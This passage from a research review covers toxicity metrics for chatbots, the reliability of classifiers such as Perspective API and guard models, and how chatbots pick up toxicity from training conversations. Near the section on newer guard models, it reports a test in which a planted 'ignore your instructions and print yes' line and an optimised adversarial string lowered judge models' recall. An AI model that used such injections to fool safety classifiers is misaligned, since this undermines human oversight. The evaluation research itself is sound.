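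No single tool has replaced Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues saved its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which researchers can use to check old results but not to score new replies. For new work, they recommend human labels where possible, and otherwise open classifiers that researchers can download and keep at a fixed version. They also cite AILuminate, a versioned safety benchmark that the non-profit MLCommons maintains, as a model for running such a project. For languages other than English, *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) calls for standard benchmarks that go beyond translated English prompts.

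### From many scores to one number

Suppose a test has N prompts and the model writes K replies to each. Let s(i, j) be the classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for reply j to prompt i. Gehman and colleagues summarise the scores in two ways, and Jain and colleagues add a plain average:

expected maximum toxicity = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ s(i, j)

toxicity probability = (number of prompts with at least one s(i, j) ≥ 0.5) / N

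average toxicity = (1/NK) × Σᵢ Σⱼ s(i, j)

The expected maximum is the score of the most toxic reply to each prompt, averaged over the prompts. The toxicity probability is the share of prompts that received at least one toxic reply. An example with three prompts and four replies to each shows how much the two measures can differ.

| Prompt | Scores of the four replies | Highest score | Toxic replies |
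|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| B | 0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C | 0.05, 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

The expected maximum toxicity is (0.7 + 0.4 + 0.6)/3, or about 0.57. Two of the three prompts have at least one toxic reply, so the toxicity probability is 2/3. But only 2 of the 12 replies are toxic, and the average toxicity is 0.25. Reading the toxicity probability as the chance that a given reply is toxic would overstate that chance by a factor of four.

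The toxicity probability also depends on the threshold. Some studies count a text as toxic only if it scores 0.7 or higher, as Lin and colleagues did when they tested Perspective API. At that threshold, the toxicity probability in the example drops to 1/3 for the same replies.

Both of Gehman and colleagues' measures also increase with the number of replies, K. If each reply has an independent chance q of being toxic, the toxicity probability is 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. If 2% of a model's replies are toxic, that probability is 8% with 4 replies, 18% with 10 and 40% with 25. Gehman and colleagues used 25 replies and Jain and colleagues used 10, so their figures are not directly comparable. GPT-3's well-known toxicity probability of 0.50 on harmless openings is also less alarming than it sounds, because a model could reach that figure with as few as 2.7% of its replies being toxic.

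The expected maximum is useful to a developer who worries about the worst thing a chatbot might write, but it doesn't measure how common such replies are. An average can be low despite a few very toxic replies if most of the others are mild. Different scores can also rank the same models differently. In Jain and colleagues' test on widely spoken languages, GPT-3.5-Turbo had the highest average toxicity of six models (0.197) but the lowest toxicity probability (0.264). Its toxic replies may have clustered on the same prompts, or many of its replies may have scored just below 0.5.

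### Scores for chatbots and harmful requests

For chatbots, Cheruvu and colleagues use a simpler measure:

response toxicity rate = 100% × (replies labelled toxic) / (all replies)

For the 12 replies above, this gives 17%. Unlike the toxicity probability, it does not rise just because a researcher samples more replies. But it counts a mild insult the same as a death threat, and it depends heavily on the contexts. Cheruvu and colleagues gave their chatbots 1,000 toxic and 1,000 harmless contexts. The rate was close to zero for the harmless ones, so they report only the rate for toxic contexts. Their figure of 50.8% for a Llama-2 chatbot trained on toxic data therefore covers only its replies to toxic contexts, not its everyday replies. The true rates are probably higher than reported, because they tuned their classifier to avoid false alarms and it caught only about 60% of the toxic replies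 in its own test.

For harmful requests, the usual measure is:

attack success rate = 100% × (requests the model complied with) / (all harmful requests)

An attack success rate can count a vague or useless answer the same as a complete guide to making a weapon. The name also causes confusion, because *Multilingual Refusal Alignment* reports an attack success rate on sentence openings, most of which contain no request for a model to comply with. A reader has to check both the prompts and the test for success before comparing two attack success rates.

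The harmfulness score is meant to capture the difference between a vague answer and a dangerous one. It is the mean of a judge model's ratings, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (fully harmful):

mean harmfulness score = (1/N) × Σᵢ hᵢ, where hᵢ is the rating of the reply to request i

Springer and colleagues used Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash as the judge. As with the AUGESC support conversations, the mean rating does not show how many replies were seriously unsafe, so the share rated 5 is also worth reporting.

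### How much results vary between runs

Chance affects all of these measures, and Fraser and colleagues tried to find out how much. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on Dolly and on Alpaca, a similar set of ordinary instructions and answers. They cut Alpaca to 14,624 examples, the size of Dolly, to keep the comparison fair. Each training run made five passes (epochs) through the data, and the researchers saved a checkpoint after each pass. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which set the starting point for a program's random choices, such as the order of the training examples.

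This design gives 100 checkpoints, and a further experiment brought the total to 150. The models answered the 440 requests in SORRY-Bench at two temperatures, which control how random the output is. At 0, a model always picks the most probable token, and at 0.7 it sometimes picks a less probable one.

Fine-tuning raised the attack success rate substantially for every combination of model and dataset, so there is little doubt about the direction of the effect. Its size is less certain. In the most extreme case, Llama after four epochs on Dolly complied with 73% of the requests under one seed and 82% under another. (Fraser and colleagues call this share a harmfulness score, which is easy to confuse with the rating from 1 to 5.)

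The nine-point gap was measured at temperature 0.7, where randomness in training and in generating the replies both contribute. It is also the largest of 20 comparisons, so typical gaps were smaller. Even so, if a paper tested each method once and reports that a new defence lowered the attack success rate by five points, the improvement could be due to chance.

Retesting the same checkpoint five times at temperature 0.7 also gave different results, generally with a wider spread for fine-tuned models than for the originals. For example, a Llama checkpoint given the same request twice for abuse of Chinese and other Asian students produced a rebuke for xenophobia one time and a racist rant the other.

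On average, the Llama checkpoints complied more often at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, but the results for different seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with a single checkpoint could have found the opposite. Temperature had no clear effect on Mistral. Fraser and colleagues did not test temperatures above 0.7, so higher settings could be worse.

The remaining 50 checkpoints came from a test of whether the training procedure itself weakens safety. The researchers kept the questions in Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the answers with ones Llama had written, then trained Llama on the rewritten datasets. Compliance rose much less than it had with the original answers, and after one epoch on the rewritten Dolly, the model was safer than before. This suggests that new content or formatting weakens safety more than the mechanics of LoRA do, at least in this one small model.

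Fraser and colleagues also ran Perspective API on the replies to hate-speech requests and found that toxicity and compliance did not always rise together. Mistral's replies became more toxic as it was trained on Dolly. Llama's average toxicity changed little, even though it complied with more requests. For example, when asked for insults to use on a mother-in-law, the fine-tuned Llama produced a weak remark about the economy. The SORRY-Bench evaluator counted this as compliance, but Perspective API gave it a toxicity score of only 0.04. A scolding reply about xenophobia counted as a refusal but scored 0.548, just over the usual threshold for toxic text.

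### A fair comparison before and after fine-tuning

To test whether fine-tuning made a chatbot more toxic, a developer should change only the model. Both models should get the same prompts, system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot), temperature and number of replies per prompt. Their replies should be scored by the same version of the same classifier, with the same threshold. Classifier services can change without notice, so it is safest to save the replies from both models and score them together.

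Measured toxicity depends heavily on the mix of prompts. Hawkins and colleagues used 2,400 prompts: 1,000 random openings from RealToxicityPrompts, 1,000 of its most toxic ones, and 400 about race, gender, age or religion. Training Gemma-2-2B on Dolly raised its toxicity rate from 0.2% to 1.4% on the random openings and from 1.1% to 10% on the most toxic ones. The overall rise would have been far smaller with random openings alone.

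Reply length is harder to control. Hawkins and colleagues stopped every reply at 50 tokens and set the temperature to 0, which makes results easy to repeat but shows only the most probable start of each reply. A limit also doesn't account for replies that end early. If a chatbot that used to write paragraphs began answering in five words after training on messenger chats, it would have fewer chances to write something toxic. Its toxicity rate could then fall even if text of the same length were just as likely to be toxic. Reporting the average length before and after training would show whether replies had become shorter.

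A comparison of two fine-tuning methods should also use the same number of training steps for both and several random seeds for each. Fraser and colleagues prefer five runs of one model to single runs of five models.

The number of prompts needed depends on how small a change the developer wants to detect. Suppose 1% of replies are toxic before fine-tuning and the developer wants to notice a rise to 3%. A standard approximation for comparing two rates p₁ and p₂ gives the number of prompts n for each model, with one reply per prompt:

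n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.03:

n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0291) / 0.0004 ≈ 765

A 90% chance of detection raises the number of prompts needed to about 1,025. With only 100 prompts, the developer would expect one toxic reply before fine-tuning and three after, a difference that could easily be chance. Hawkins and colleagues had only 100 prompts about religion, so the rise in Llama-3.1-8B's toxic replies from 4 to 9 after Meta's own tuning doesn't support a conclusion about religion.

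Using the same prompts for both models can reduce the number of prompts needed, because the developer can then look only at those whose label changed. About 390 prompts are enough in the best case, where every prompt that got a toxic reply from the earlier model also gets one from the later model. If the two models fail on unrelated prompts, using the same prompts does not reduce the number needed.

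Adding prompts helps more than adding replies per prompt, since replies to the same prompt tend to be similar. With K replies per prompt whose labels have a correlation of r, the total number of replies needed grows by a factor of 1 + (K − 1)r. For ten replies per prompt and r = 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so the developer needs about 285 prompts and 2,850 replies.

By the same formula, SORRY-Bench with one reply per request would detect a rise from 1% to 3% only slightly more than half the time, and HEx-PHI a little less than half. This is rarely a problem in research on fine-tuning, where attack success rates often jump by tens of points. It matters much more for a company that wants to show its chatbot is as safe as before.

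None of these numbers accounts for differences between training runs. Testing one fine-tuned checkpoint on even 10,000 prompts could show that it is more toxic than the original, but not that fine-tuning on the same data with another seed would increase toxicity by the same amount.

### Why usefulness has to be reported too

A chatbot can score well on toxicity measures without being useful. One that answers every message with "I see" would have a response toxicity rate of zero, and one that refuses everything would have an attack success rate of zero. Less extreme cases appear in real results. Among the multilingual models that Jain and colleagues compared, the smallest Bloomz model had the lowest average toxicity, but they suspect this was because its completions were short and poor. Its completions averaged 96 characters, against 524 for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

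Safety scores alone can also mislead in research on safe fine-tuning, because the easiest way to keep a model's safety training intact is to hardly train the model at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary fine-tuning on SAMSum raises the ROUGE score from 30 to 45 and the attack success rate from 2% to 20%. A defence that keeps the attack success rate at 2% but raises ROUGE only to 31 has mostly prevented the model from learning the task. A paper should therefore report both safety and ROUGE for the original model, the ordinarily fine-tuned model and the defended model. Gliwa and colleagues found that ROUGE is a crude measure of quality, but it can still show when a model has learned almost nothing.

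ROUGE works less well for open conversation, where many different replies would be fine. Cheruvu and colleagues instead use three other measures on 1,000 harmless contexts. Perplexity is based on the training loss:

perplexity = exp(loss / number of tokens in the target replies)

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. Fréchet BERT distance measures how much the model's replies, as a group, differ from real replies. Lower is better for both scores. GRADE rates from 0 to 1 how well a reply fits its context. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) similarly reports fluency and diversity alongside toxicity, since training against toxicity can make text less fluent and less diverse.

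These measures could still miss a chatbot that has become too cautious. Cheruvu and colleagues took their harmless contexts from PersonaChat, in which crowdworkers make small talk in assigned roles. Even an overcautious model is unlikely to refuse small talk about pets or hobbies. To test for excessive refusals, a developer also needs harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program.

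## How far can automatic toxicity classifiers be trusted on dialogue?

Every rate in the previous section depends on labels from a classifier or a judge model. Those labels are fairly reliable for open abuse in English but much less reliable for replies that are harmful only in context. Some classifiers also flag harmless sentences because they mention a minority group.

### Five types of classifier

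| Type | Example | Text it reads | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment scorer | Perspective API | One short text | Comments from online forums |
| Hate speech model | The Dynabench RoBERTa classifier | One short text | Entries that people wrote to fool earlier versions |
| Moderation service | OpenAI's moderation service | Any text the developer submits | A fine-tuned GPT model; outside auditors cannot inspect the data |
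| Guard model | Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard | A conversation with the speakers marked | Labelled user messages and replies |
| General model as judge | GPT-5.2, Llama-2-Chat | Anything that fits in the prompt | No special training for this task |

A comment scorer rates one text at a time. A developer can paste a user's message and the chatbot's reply together, but the scorer can't distinguish the user's words from the chatbot's. Perspective's training labels also differ from its published definition of toxicity, as Hartmann and colleagues point out. The definition covers comments that are both rude and likely to drive people away, while annotators could label a comment toxic for either reason alone.

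Guard models are language models fine-tuned to label conversations. Meta made the first Llama Guard from Llama-2-7B, according to *ExpGuard* (2026). It labels users' messages and the assistant's replies in a multi-turn chat format, so it has context that a comment scorer lacks. The current Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and also accepts images, according to *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026). Alibaba trained a competitor, Qwen3Guard, on more than 1.19 million samples. It labels content as safe, controversial or unsafe, according to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026). The measured toxicity rate can change a lot depending on whether a developer counts "controversial" as toxic.

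A developer can get a judgement from a general model with only a prompt. This option is the most flexible, but its results depend most on the prompt's wording.

### Llama-2-Chat against two commercial services

Cheruvu and colleagues compared a general model with Perspective and OpenAI's service on conversations. They showed Llama-2-Chat a context and a reply and asked whether it was safe to generate the next turn. They then compared the model's log-probabilities for the two possible answers, ℓ(yes) and ℓ(no):

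P(no) = exp(ℓ(no)) / [exp(ℓ(yes)) + exp(ℓ(no))]

The method labels a sample toxic if P(no) is at least 0.5. It needs no labelled examples because it relies on the model's existing safety training.

The researchers used two test sets, each half toxic. The first had 24,000 samples, and its toxic half consisted of offensive replies. The second had 4,400, and its toxic half came from three DiaSafety classes: agreeing with a toxic statement, expressing a biased opinion and ignoring a risk. Recall is the share of toxic samples that a classifier flagged, and precision is the share of flagged samples that were toxic. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

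| Classifier | Offensive: recall | Offensive: F1 | Context-dependent: recall | Context-dependent: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 81.9% | 88.8% | 83.2% | 89.4% |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B | 85.8% | 91.2% | 81.3% | 88.5% |
| Llama-2-Chat 70B | 72.9% | 79.6% | 68.1% | 76.2% |
| OpenAI's service | 55.3% | 71.0% | 64.4% | 78.1% |
| Perspective API | 52.1% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 71.6% |

Averaged over the two sets, F1 was 90.3% for Llama-2-Chat, 74.5% for OpenAI's service and 70% for Perspective. The Llama-2-Chat figure combines the best Llama model for each set, but the 13B model alone would have averaged 89.8%. The wording of the question mattered more than this choice. Across the ten versions Cheruvu and colleagues tried, the largest model's recall on offensive replies had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

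Both commercial services had precision above 99%, so they performed worse almost entirely because of lower recall. Perspective flagged only 0.4% of the harmless samples in the offensive set at the usual threshold of 0.5. With a lower threshold, it would have caught more toxic replies and might have narrowed the gap, but Cheruvu and colleagues did not try one.

The results for individual classes are more worrying.

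| Recall on | OpenAI's service | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|
| Biased opinions | 83.7% | 50.5% |
| Agreement with a toxic statement | 69.5% | 84.0% |
| Ignoring a risk to the user | 36.5% | 19.7% |

Perspective's 84.0% is surprising because Sun and colleagues had removed replies that looked unsafe on their own. It was probably detecting the toxic statement in the context rather than the chatbot's agreement with it. If so, it would also flag a chatbot that objected to the statement. When a chatbot dismisses a user's despair, neither message has to contain abuse, and Perspective misses four in five such replies. A developer who relied on it could conclude that a chatbot was safe even though it regularly dismissed users in distress.

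OpenAI has since changed its moderation model, so its figures may be out of date.

### Does the comparison measure toxicity or topic?

All the harmless samples were small talk from PersonaChat. The toxic ones came from DiaSafety, Reddit and chats in which people provoked a bot, so the two groups differ in topic and style as well as in toxicity. A classifier that flagged every unpleasant subject would do well on this test even if it couldn't tell whether a reply was toxic.

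Cheruvu and colleagues gave Llama-2-Chat no labelled examples, so it had no chance to learn which dataset was which. But it may have flagged samples simply because a user mentioned suicide. For example, it might flag both "Everyone has weeks like that", which is an unsafe reply to a user in despair, and "That sounds awful, is anyone with you?", which is a good one. The 7B and 13B models flagged only 2% to 3% of harmless samples, but those samples were small talk, where people rarely mention despair.

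Results from another classifier in the same study suggest that the easy harmless samples helped raise Llama-2-Chat's score. To grade their chatbots, Cheruvu and colleagues trained a BERT model, a small text classifier, on data that included 12,000 harmless examples from the same datasets as the toxic ones. On offensive replies it reached a precision of 91.27% and a recall of 59.93%. Its F1 of about 72% was far below Llama-2-Chat's 91%, even though BERT was trained on 12,000 toxic examples of the right kind. The comparison is only suggestive, because BERT is a much smaller model and the researchers set its threshold to avoid false alarms.

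Similar shortcuts have affected other tests. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared classifiers on harmful requests, some of them written by an uncensored Mistral model. A small Mistral model came first by a wide margin, detecting 97%. When the researchers had a different model paraphrase the machine-written requests, its score fell to 94%, while the other classifiers' scores barely changed. The Mistral classifier had apparently been responding to the style of its own model family. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports a comparable problem in a set of multi-turn conversations, where length alone gave a clue to the label.

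This objection applies mostly to Llama-2-Chat's lead. Recall depends only on the toxic samples, so Perspective would have missed just as many ignored risks if the harmless conversations had been different. To find out whether Llama-2-Chat's classifications depend on the reply or on the topic, researchers would need to test it on safe and unsafe replies to the same messages.

Training a classifier on another toxicity dataset doesn't solve the problem either. Cheruvu and colleagues tested a T5 model from earlier work that had transferred well between datasets, but its F1 was 48.9% on the offensive set and 60.2% on the context-dependent one.

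### Newer guard models and judges

Current guard models do very well on harmful requests. Waibl and colleagues tested 33 systems from 17 developers, and the best detected 93% to 96% of harmful content. When "controversial" counted as harmful, Qwen3Guard's 8B version caught 95.8% of harmful replies with a false-positive rate of 0.0%. GPT-5.2 did about as well but took roughly nine times as long per item. The small Mistral model caught 96.1% of harmful replies but also flagged 6.9% of harmless ones.

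Those figures are good evidence about harmful compliance but a poor guide to toxic dialogue. Waibl and colleagues excluded borderline content and multi-turn attacks. They also left hate speech out of the test on replies, because models tend to answer hateful statements by agreeing with them, which adds little new harmful information. But that agreement is one of the failures chatbot developers want to catch.

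Results on whole conversations are even better, though they may overstate how well the classifiers work. *Stateful Guardrails* reports near-perfect scores for small versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, and for GPT-4o-mini as a judge. However, the conversations were synthetic. Each system also needed the full transcript, so the results don't show how early in a conversation it would detect a problem.

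Unlike comment scorers, judge models can also be misled by instructions in the text they are judging. Cheruvu and colleagues added a line to toxic samples telling the classifier to ignore its instructions and print "yes". The added line failed when they put their own question after the conversation, but would otherwise have lowered recall by about 38%. A string of characters that an optimisation program had chosen to fool the model lowered recall by 52% even when the question came last, although an attacker would need access to the classifier to produce it. Ordinary chat logs are unlikely to contain such strings, but a developer who scrapes public forums can't rule them out.

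### Correcting a toxicity count

If a classifier flags F replies, about F × precision of them are toxic. These are only part of all the toxic replies, so dividing by recall gives an estimate of the total:

estimated toxic replies = F × precision / recall

Suppose the BERT classifier, with its precision of 91.27% and recall of 59.93%, flags 300 replies in 1,000:

300 × 0.9127 / 0.5993 ≈ 457

Of the flagged replies, 274 are toxic and 26 are false alarms. The classifier has missed another 183.

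This calculation assumes the same precision as in the original test, but precision depends on how common toxic text is. A mostly harmless chat log has many more harmless replies that could be flagged by mistake and far fewer toxic ones to find. The validation data for the BERT classifier were 20% toxic. If the published precision applies to that mix, the classifier flags about 1.43% of harmless replies. The table shows what would happen at other rates of toxicity, with recall unchanged.

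| Toxic replies in 1,000 | Toxic and flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 14 | 30% |
| 50 | 30 | 14 | 69% |
| 200 | 120 | 11 | 91% |
| 500 | 300 | 7 | 98% |

In the first row the classifier flags 20 replies, and the simple correction turns these into 30 toxic ones, three times the true number. A better correction uses the false-positive rate f, which concerns only harmless text and therefore doesn't depend directly on the mix:

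toxic share = (flagged share − f) / (recall − f)

If 20 of 1,000 replies are flagged, this gives about 10 toxic replies, which is correct. If 300 are flagged, it gives about 488, somewhat more than the first estimate of 457.

The same correction would raise the response toxicity rate of the Llama-2 chatbot trained on offensive data from 50.8% to about 84%, and that of the version trained only on harmless data from 8.8% to about 13%. These estimates are rough because recall and f can also change with the kind of text. OpenAI's service, for example, caught biased opinions at more than twice the rate it caught ignored risks. It is safer to estimate both recall and f by having people label random samples of the chatbot's own flagged and unflagged replies. The unflagged sample is necessary to find out what the classifier missed.

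Perspective's developers normalised its scores to a mix of half toxic and half harmless comments. Even if a score of 0.9 meant a 90% chance of toxicity in that mix, a message with the same score would have only about an 8% chance of being toxic in a chat log where 1% of messages are toxic.

### Dialect, identity terms, slurs and quotations

*Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five commercial moderation services, including Perspective and OpenAI's, using more than five million queries in 2024. The services' error rates varied widely between datasets, each of which was about half hate speech.

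| Dataset | Perspective: false alarms | Perspective: missed | OpenAI: false alarms | OpenAI: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments (long, explicit) | 3.3% | 20.9% | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| HateXplain (short, explicit) | 42.3% | 20.6% | 41.1% | 8.9% |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus (implicit) | 21.8% | 55.0% | 9.0% | 53.4% |

Perspective did best on Civil Comments, perhaps because Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it, also had that dataset labelled for toxicity. Perspective missed 75.4% of the hate in ToxiGen, which is machine-written and mostly implicit.

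Identity terms cause many of the false alarms. In an early test, Jigsaw found that Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. The 2025 audit replaced words for majority groups with words for minorities in otherwise unchanged sentences. The word "gay" raised scores by 0.24 on average, enough to push a sentence from 0.3 to over the usual threshold. In the worst case, Google's separate moderation service labeled 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people toxic, although only 200 were hateful and the other 200 were harmless.

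Two of the researchers also read a sample of the false alarms and sorted them by cause.

| Cause of the false alarm | Perspective | OpenAI | Range across five services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence that names a group | 6% | 15% | 6–27% |
| Dialect | 5% | 7% | 1–7% |
| Reclaimed slur | 0% | 10% | 0–10% |
| Other non-hateful use of a slur | 23% | 13% | 5–23% |
| Counterspeech (text that opposes hate) | 9% | 6% | 6–9% |

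These percentages are shares of each service's errors, so the 10% for OpenAI does not mean that its service misjudges one reclaimed slur in ten. Perspective may still handle reclaimed slurs poorly despite its 0%, since Hartmann and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which it flagged them too often. The readers also thought that 13% of Perspective's supposed false alarms were hateful, so some of the errors were in the datasets' labels.

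Dialect may account for only a small share overall, but it is a larger problem for a chatbot whose users mostly speak that dialect. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective flags African-American English disproportionately often, as academic classifiers also do. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues found in *Toxic Bias* that Perspective also overrates the toxicity of German text. In at least one case it underrated toxicity in Hindi, giving an abusive word a score of 0.10 and its English equivalent 0.97.

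Classifiers can also wrongly flag quoted abuse, as in "Tom called Maya useless", which matters most for summaries. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, using replies that repeat a hateful claim to reject it. One of their examples traces the claim that Jews are born greedy to medieval stereotypes.

| Classifier | Counterspeech labelled as hate | Hate speech missed |
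|---|---|---|
| Perspective, toxicity score | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| A RoBERTa hate speech model | 17.8% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |

The margins of error are five to ten points, so the ranking of the two GPT models could be due to chance, but the general models made fewer errors of both kinds than Perspective. Gligorić and colleagues reduced the errors further with a prompt that explained the difference between using words and mentioning them. Although they tested arguments against hate and misinformation rather than summaries, a judge model with such a prompt looks like a better choice than a comment scorer for summaries of abusive chats. The judge would still need the original chat to detect invented insults.

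### The end of Perspective API

Perspective's shutdown will affect a large body of research. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 83 compared other systems against it, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to study online discussion, 29 used it to filter training data, and 18 critiqued it.

Jigsaw's unannounced retraining makes many of the results hard to compare, and without version numbers researchers can't tell which model produced a score.

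Developers who use Perspective both to filter training data and to grade the resulting model may also miss the filter's errors. If they filter a chat log with it before training a chatbot, replies that make light of a user's despair mostly get through. The chatbot may learn to write similar replies, which Perspective will mostly miss too, so the measured toxicity rate would be low even though the filter had failed. If the filter has instead removed harmless messages in African-American English, running Perspective on the chatbot's output can't show that the chatbot now handles that dialect badly. Google and DeepMind have both reported filtering pretraining text with Perspective, according to Hartmann and colleagues.

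A second classifier helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, is a weak check on Perspective because its developers trained it on data from public competitions run by Jigsaw, which also built Perspective.

Perspective API ends on 31 December 2026, and its closure notice offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Each possible replacement has drawbacks.

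| Replacement | Advantage | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Open, and researchers can keep a fixed version | Covers 7 languages against Perspective's 18; scores profanity as toxic whatever the tone |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Free, with thirteen categories | The categories are fixed, and the model can change without a change of name |
| Llama Guard or ShieldGemma | Developers can write their own definition into the prompt | Scores from different prompts are not comparable |
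| General model as judge | Can read the whole context and follow detailed instructions | Sensitive to wording and to instructions in the text |

According to Hartmann and colleagues, no existing classifier combines a fixed version with a clear statement of what it measures. They propose that researchers build and govern a successor to Perspective, independent of any company. It would take the speaker, the target and the earlier messages as input, and its score would reflect how much people agree that a text is toxic. Such a tool would suit dialogue much better than Perspective does, but nobody has built it, and storing who said what to whom raises privacy problems. Hartmann and colleagues have also asked Jigsaw to release its models and annotation guidelines.

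Developers with older Perspective results can still score a sample of their chatbot's replies with both Perspective and its replacement before Perspective closes. Otherwise, they won't be able to tell whether a later change in the toxicity rate comes from the chatbot or the new classifier.

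## How do models pick up toxicity from the conversations they are trained on?

Models pick up toxicity mostly by imitating the conversations they are trained on. On public forums, people often respond to an abusive message with more abuse or with agreement. In *The Cringe Loss*, Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022) describe toxic answers to toxic statements as very common online and say that chatbots tend to inherit the habit.

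A classifier judged only 59.4% of replies to toxic comments safe when they came from a version of Meta's BlenderBot trained on Reddit conversations. When a comment hoped that some people would die, the chatbot objected to them dying but added, "I do want to see them go out with a bang." It answered a line of obscenities with "I don't know why you're getting downvoted." A Reddit user might well have written that reply, though nobody can downvote a message in a private chat.

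### How closely chatbots copy people

Roller, Dinan and colleagues measured the resemblance in an earlier paper, *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020). They gave a small model contexts from Reddit and from small talk between crowdworkers, then ran a safety classifier on its replies and on the replies people had written.

| Who wrote the replies | Unsafe, Reddit contexts | Unsafe, small talk |
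|---|---|---|
| People | 18.5% | 3.8% |
| Model trained on Reddit | 17.8% | 12.1% |
| The same model after fine-tuning on polite conversations | 9.5% | 1.6% |

In Reddit conversations, the model gave unsafe replies about as often as the people whose conversations it was trained on. In small talk, it gave them three times as often as the crowdworkers did, so it had carried over the way people talk on Reddit. Few of its unsafe replies contained swear words. A list of banned words flagged 4.4% of its replies on Reddit and 0.1% in small talk, far fewer than the classifier did.

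Training on polite conversations improved the model, but nearly one in ten of its replies to Reddit contexts was still unsafe. Roller and colleagues point out that models tend to copy the text they are given, so an abusive user could get toxic replies even from a chatbot trained on clean data.

### ToxiChat and the habit of agreeing

Agreement with an offensive comment is harder to notice than an insult. Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Just Say No*, studied such agreement with ToxiChat, a set of 2,000 Reddit threads from 2019. They chose half of the threads because a classifier had marked the last comment as offensive. They then had GPT-3 and DialoGPT, a chatbot trained on 147 million Reddit threads, each add a reply to every thread.

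Five crowdworkers labelled every comment and reply in each thread for offensiveness and stance. A text was offensive if it was toxic, rude or disrespectful towards a person or group. Its stance was whether it agreed with, disagreed with or was neutral towards each earlier comment. Two of the five votes were enough for an "offensive" or "agree" label.

People agreed with offensive comments in 42% of their replies to them, compared with 13% for safe comments. DialoGPT and GPT-3 were both almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. Baheti and colleagues suspect that Reddit users who dislike an offensive comment mostly don't reply to it. If so, the training data leave out most of these users' disapproval, and a model trained on the remaining replies will overestimate how welcome such comments are.

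The individual stance labels are unreliable. Crowdworkers agreed little beyond chance (0.22, where 1 is perfect), and they judged a quarter of DialoGPT's replies implausible as replies. The combined labels proved more reliable when the researchers compared them with one annotator's careful labels for 40 threads. In an automatic analysis of five million threads, people also agreed with offensive comments about three times as often as with other comments.

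DialoGPT's developers removed threads with offensive phrases before training. This seems to have reduced the chatbot's profanity more than its offensiveness. Only 3% of its offensive replies contained profanity, compared with 66% of Reddit users'. It still wrote 179 offensive replies to the 2,000 threads, while GPT-3 wrote 389.

A further experiment showed that a model can become less offensive while agreeing more often with offensive comments. Baheti and colleagues fine-tuned DialoGPT on replies that their classifiers labelled safe, then tested it on 500 threads that ended in an offensive comment. Offensive replies fell from 29.6% to 16.0%, but agreement with the offensive comments rose from 13.8% to 18.4%. When the training replies were limited to those labelled both safe and neutral in stance, agreement fell to 9.0%. Human judges found a smaller improvement, with agreement falling from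 21.2% before this second kind of training to 17.2% after it.

BlenderBot showed the same pattern. Of the four models that people judged, it gave the fewest offensive replies (13.6%) but agreed most often (26.0%), often opening with "I know right?" Sun and colleagues found the same combination in DiaSafety. A developer who selects training replies only for politeness may therefore produce a chatbot that agrees with abuse in polite language.

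### Do later models still copy the tone?

Models pick up toxicity from the conversations they are trained on, although the developer's own tuning weakens the effect. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) gave several open models toxic and harmless text to continue and scored the continuations with Perspective API. Models labelled "Instruct" are the versions that the developers had trained to follow instructions.

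| Model | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.8% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 62.8% | 2.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.5% | 21.7% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 79.3% | 4.7% |

These percentages probably overstate how often the models are toxic. Zhang and colleagues describe the toxicity probability as an average score, but this can't be right because Llama's average maximum score on toxic prompts was only 0.84. The figure is more likely the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, a measure used by Gehman and colleagues. The prompts were also unfinished sentences rather than user messages, and an abusive sentence is most naturally completed with more abuse. The gap between the ordinary and Instruct versions is more useful, and it also shows how much toxicity could return if fine-tuning on chat logs undoes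 the earlier tuning.

### Training three chatbots on toxic conversations

Unlike these studies, Cheruvu and colleagues deliberately added toxic conversations to a fine-tuning dataset and measured the difference before testing their defence. They used full fine-tuning for BART, a general text model with 140 million parameters, and for a BlenderBot with 400 million. For the safety-trained Llama-2-Chat, which has seven billion, they used a memory-saving form of LoRA.

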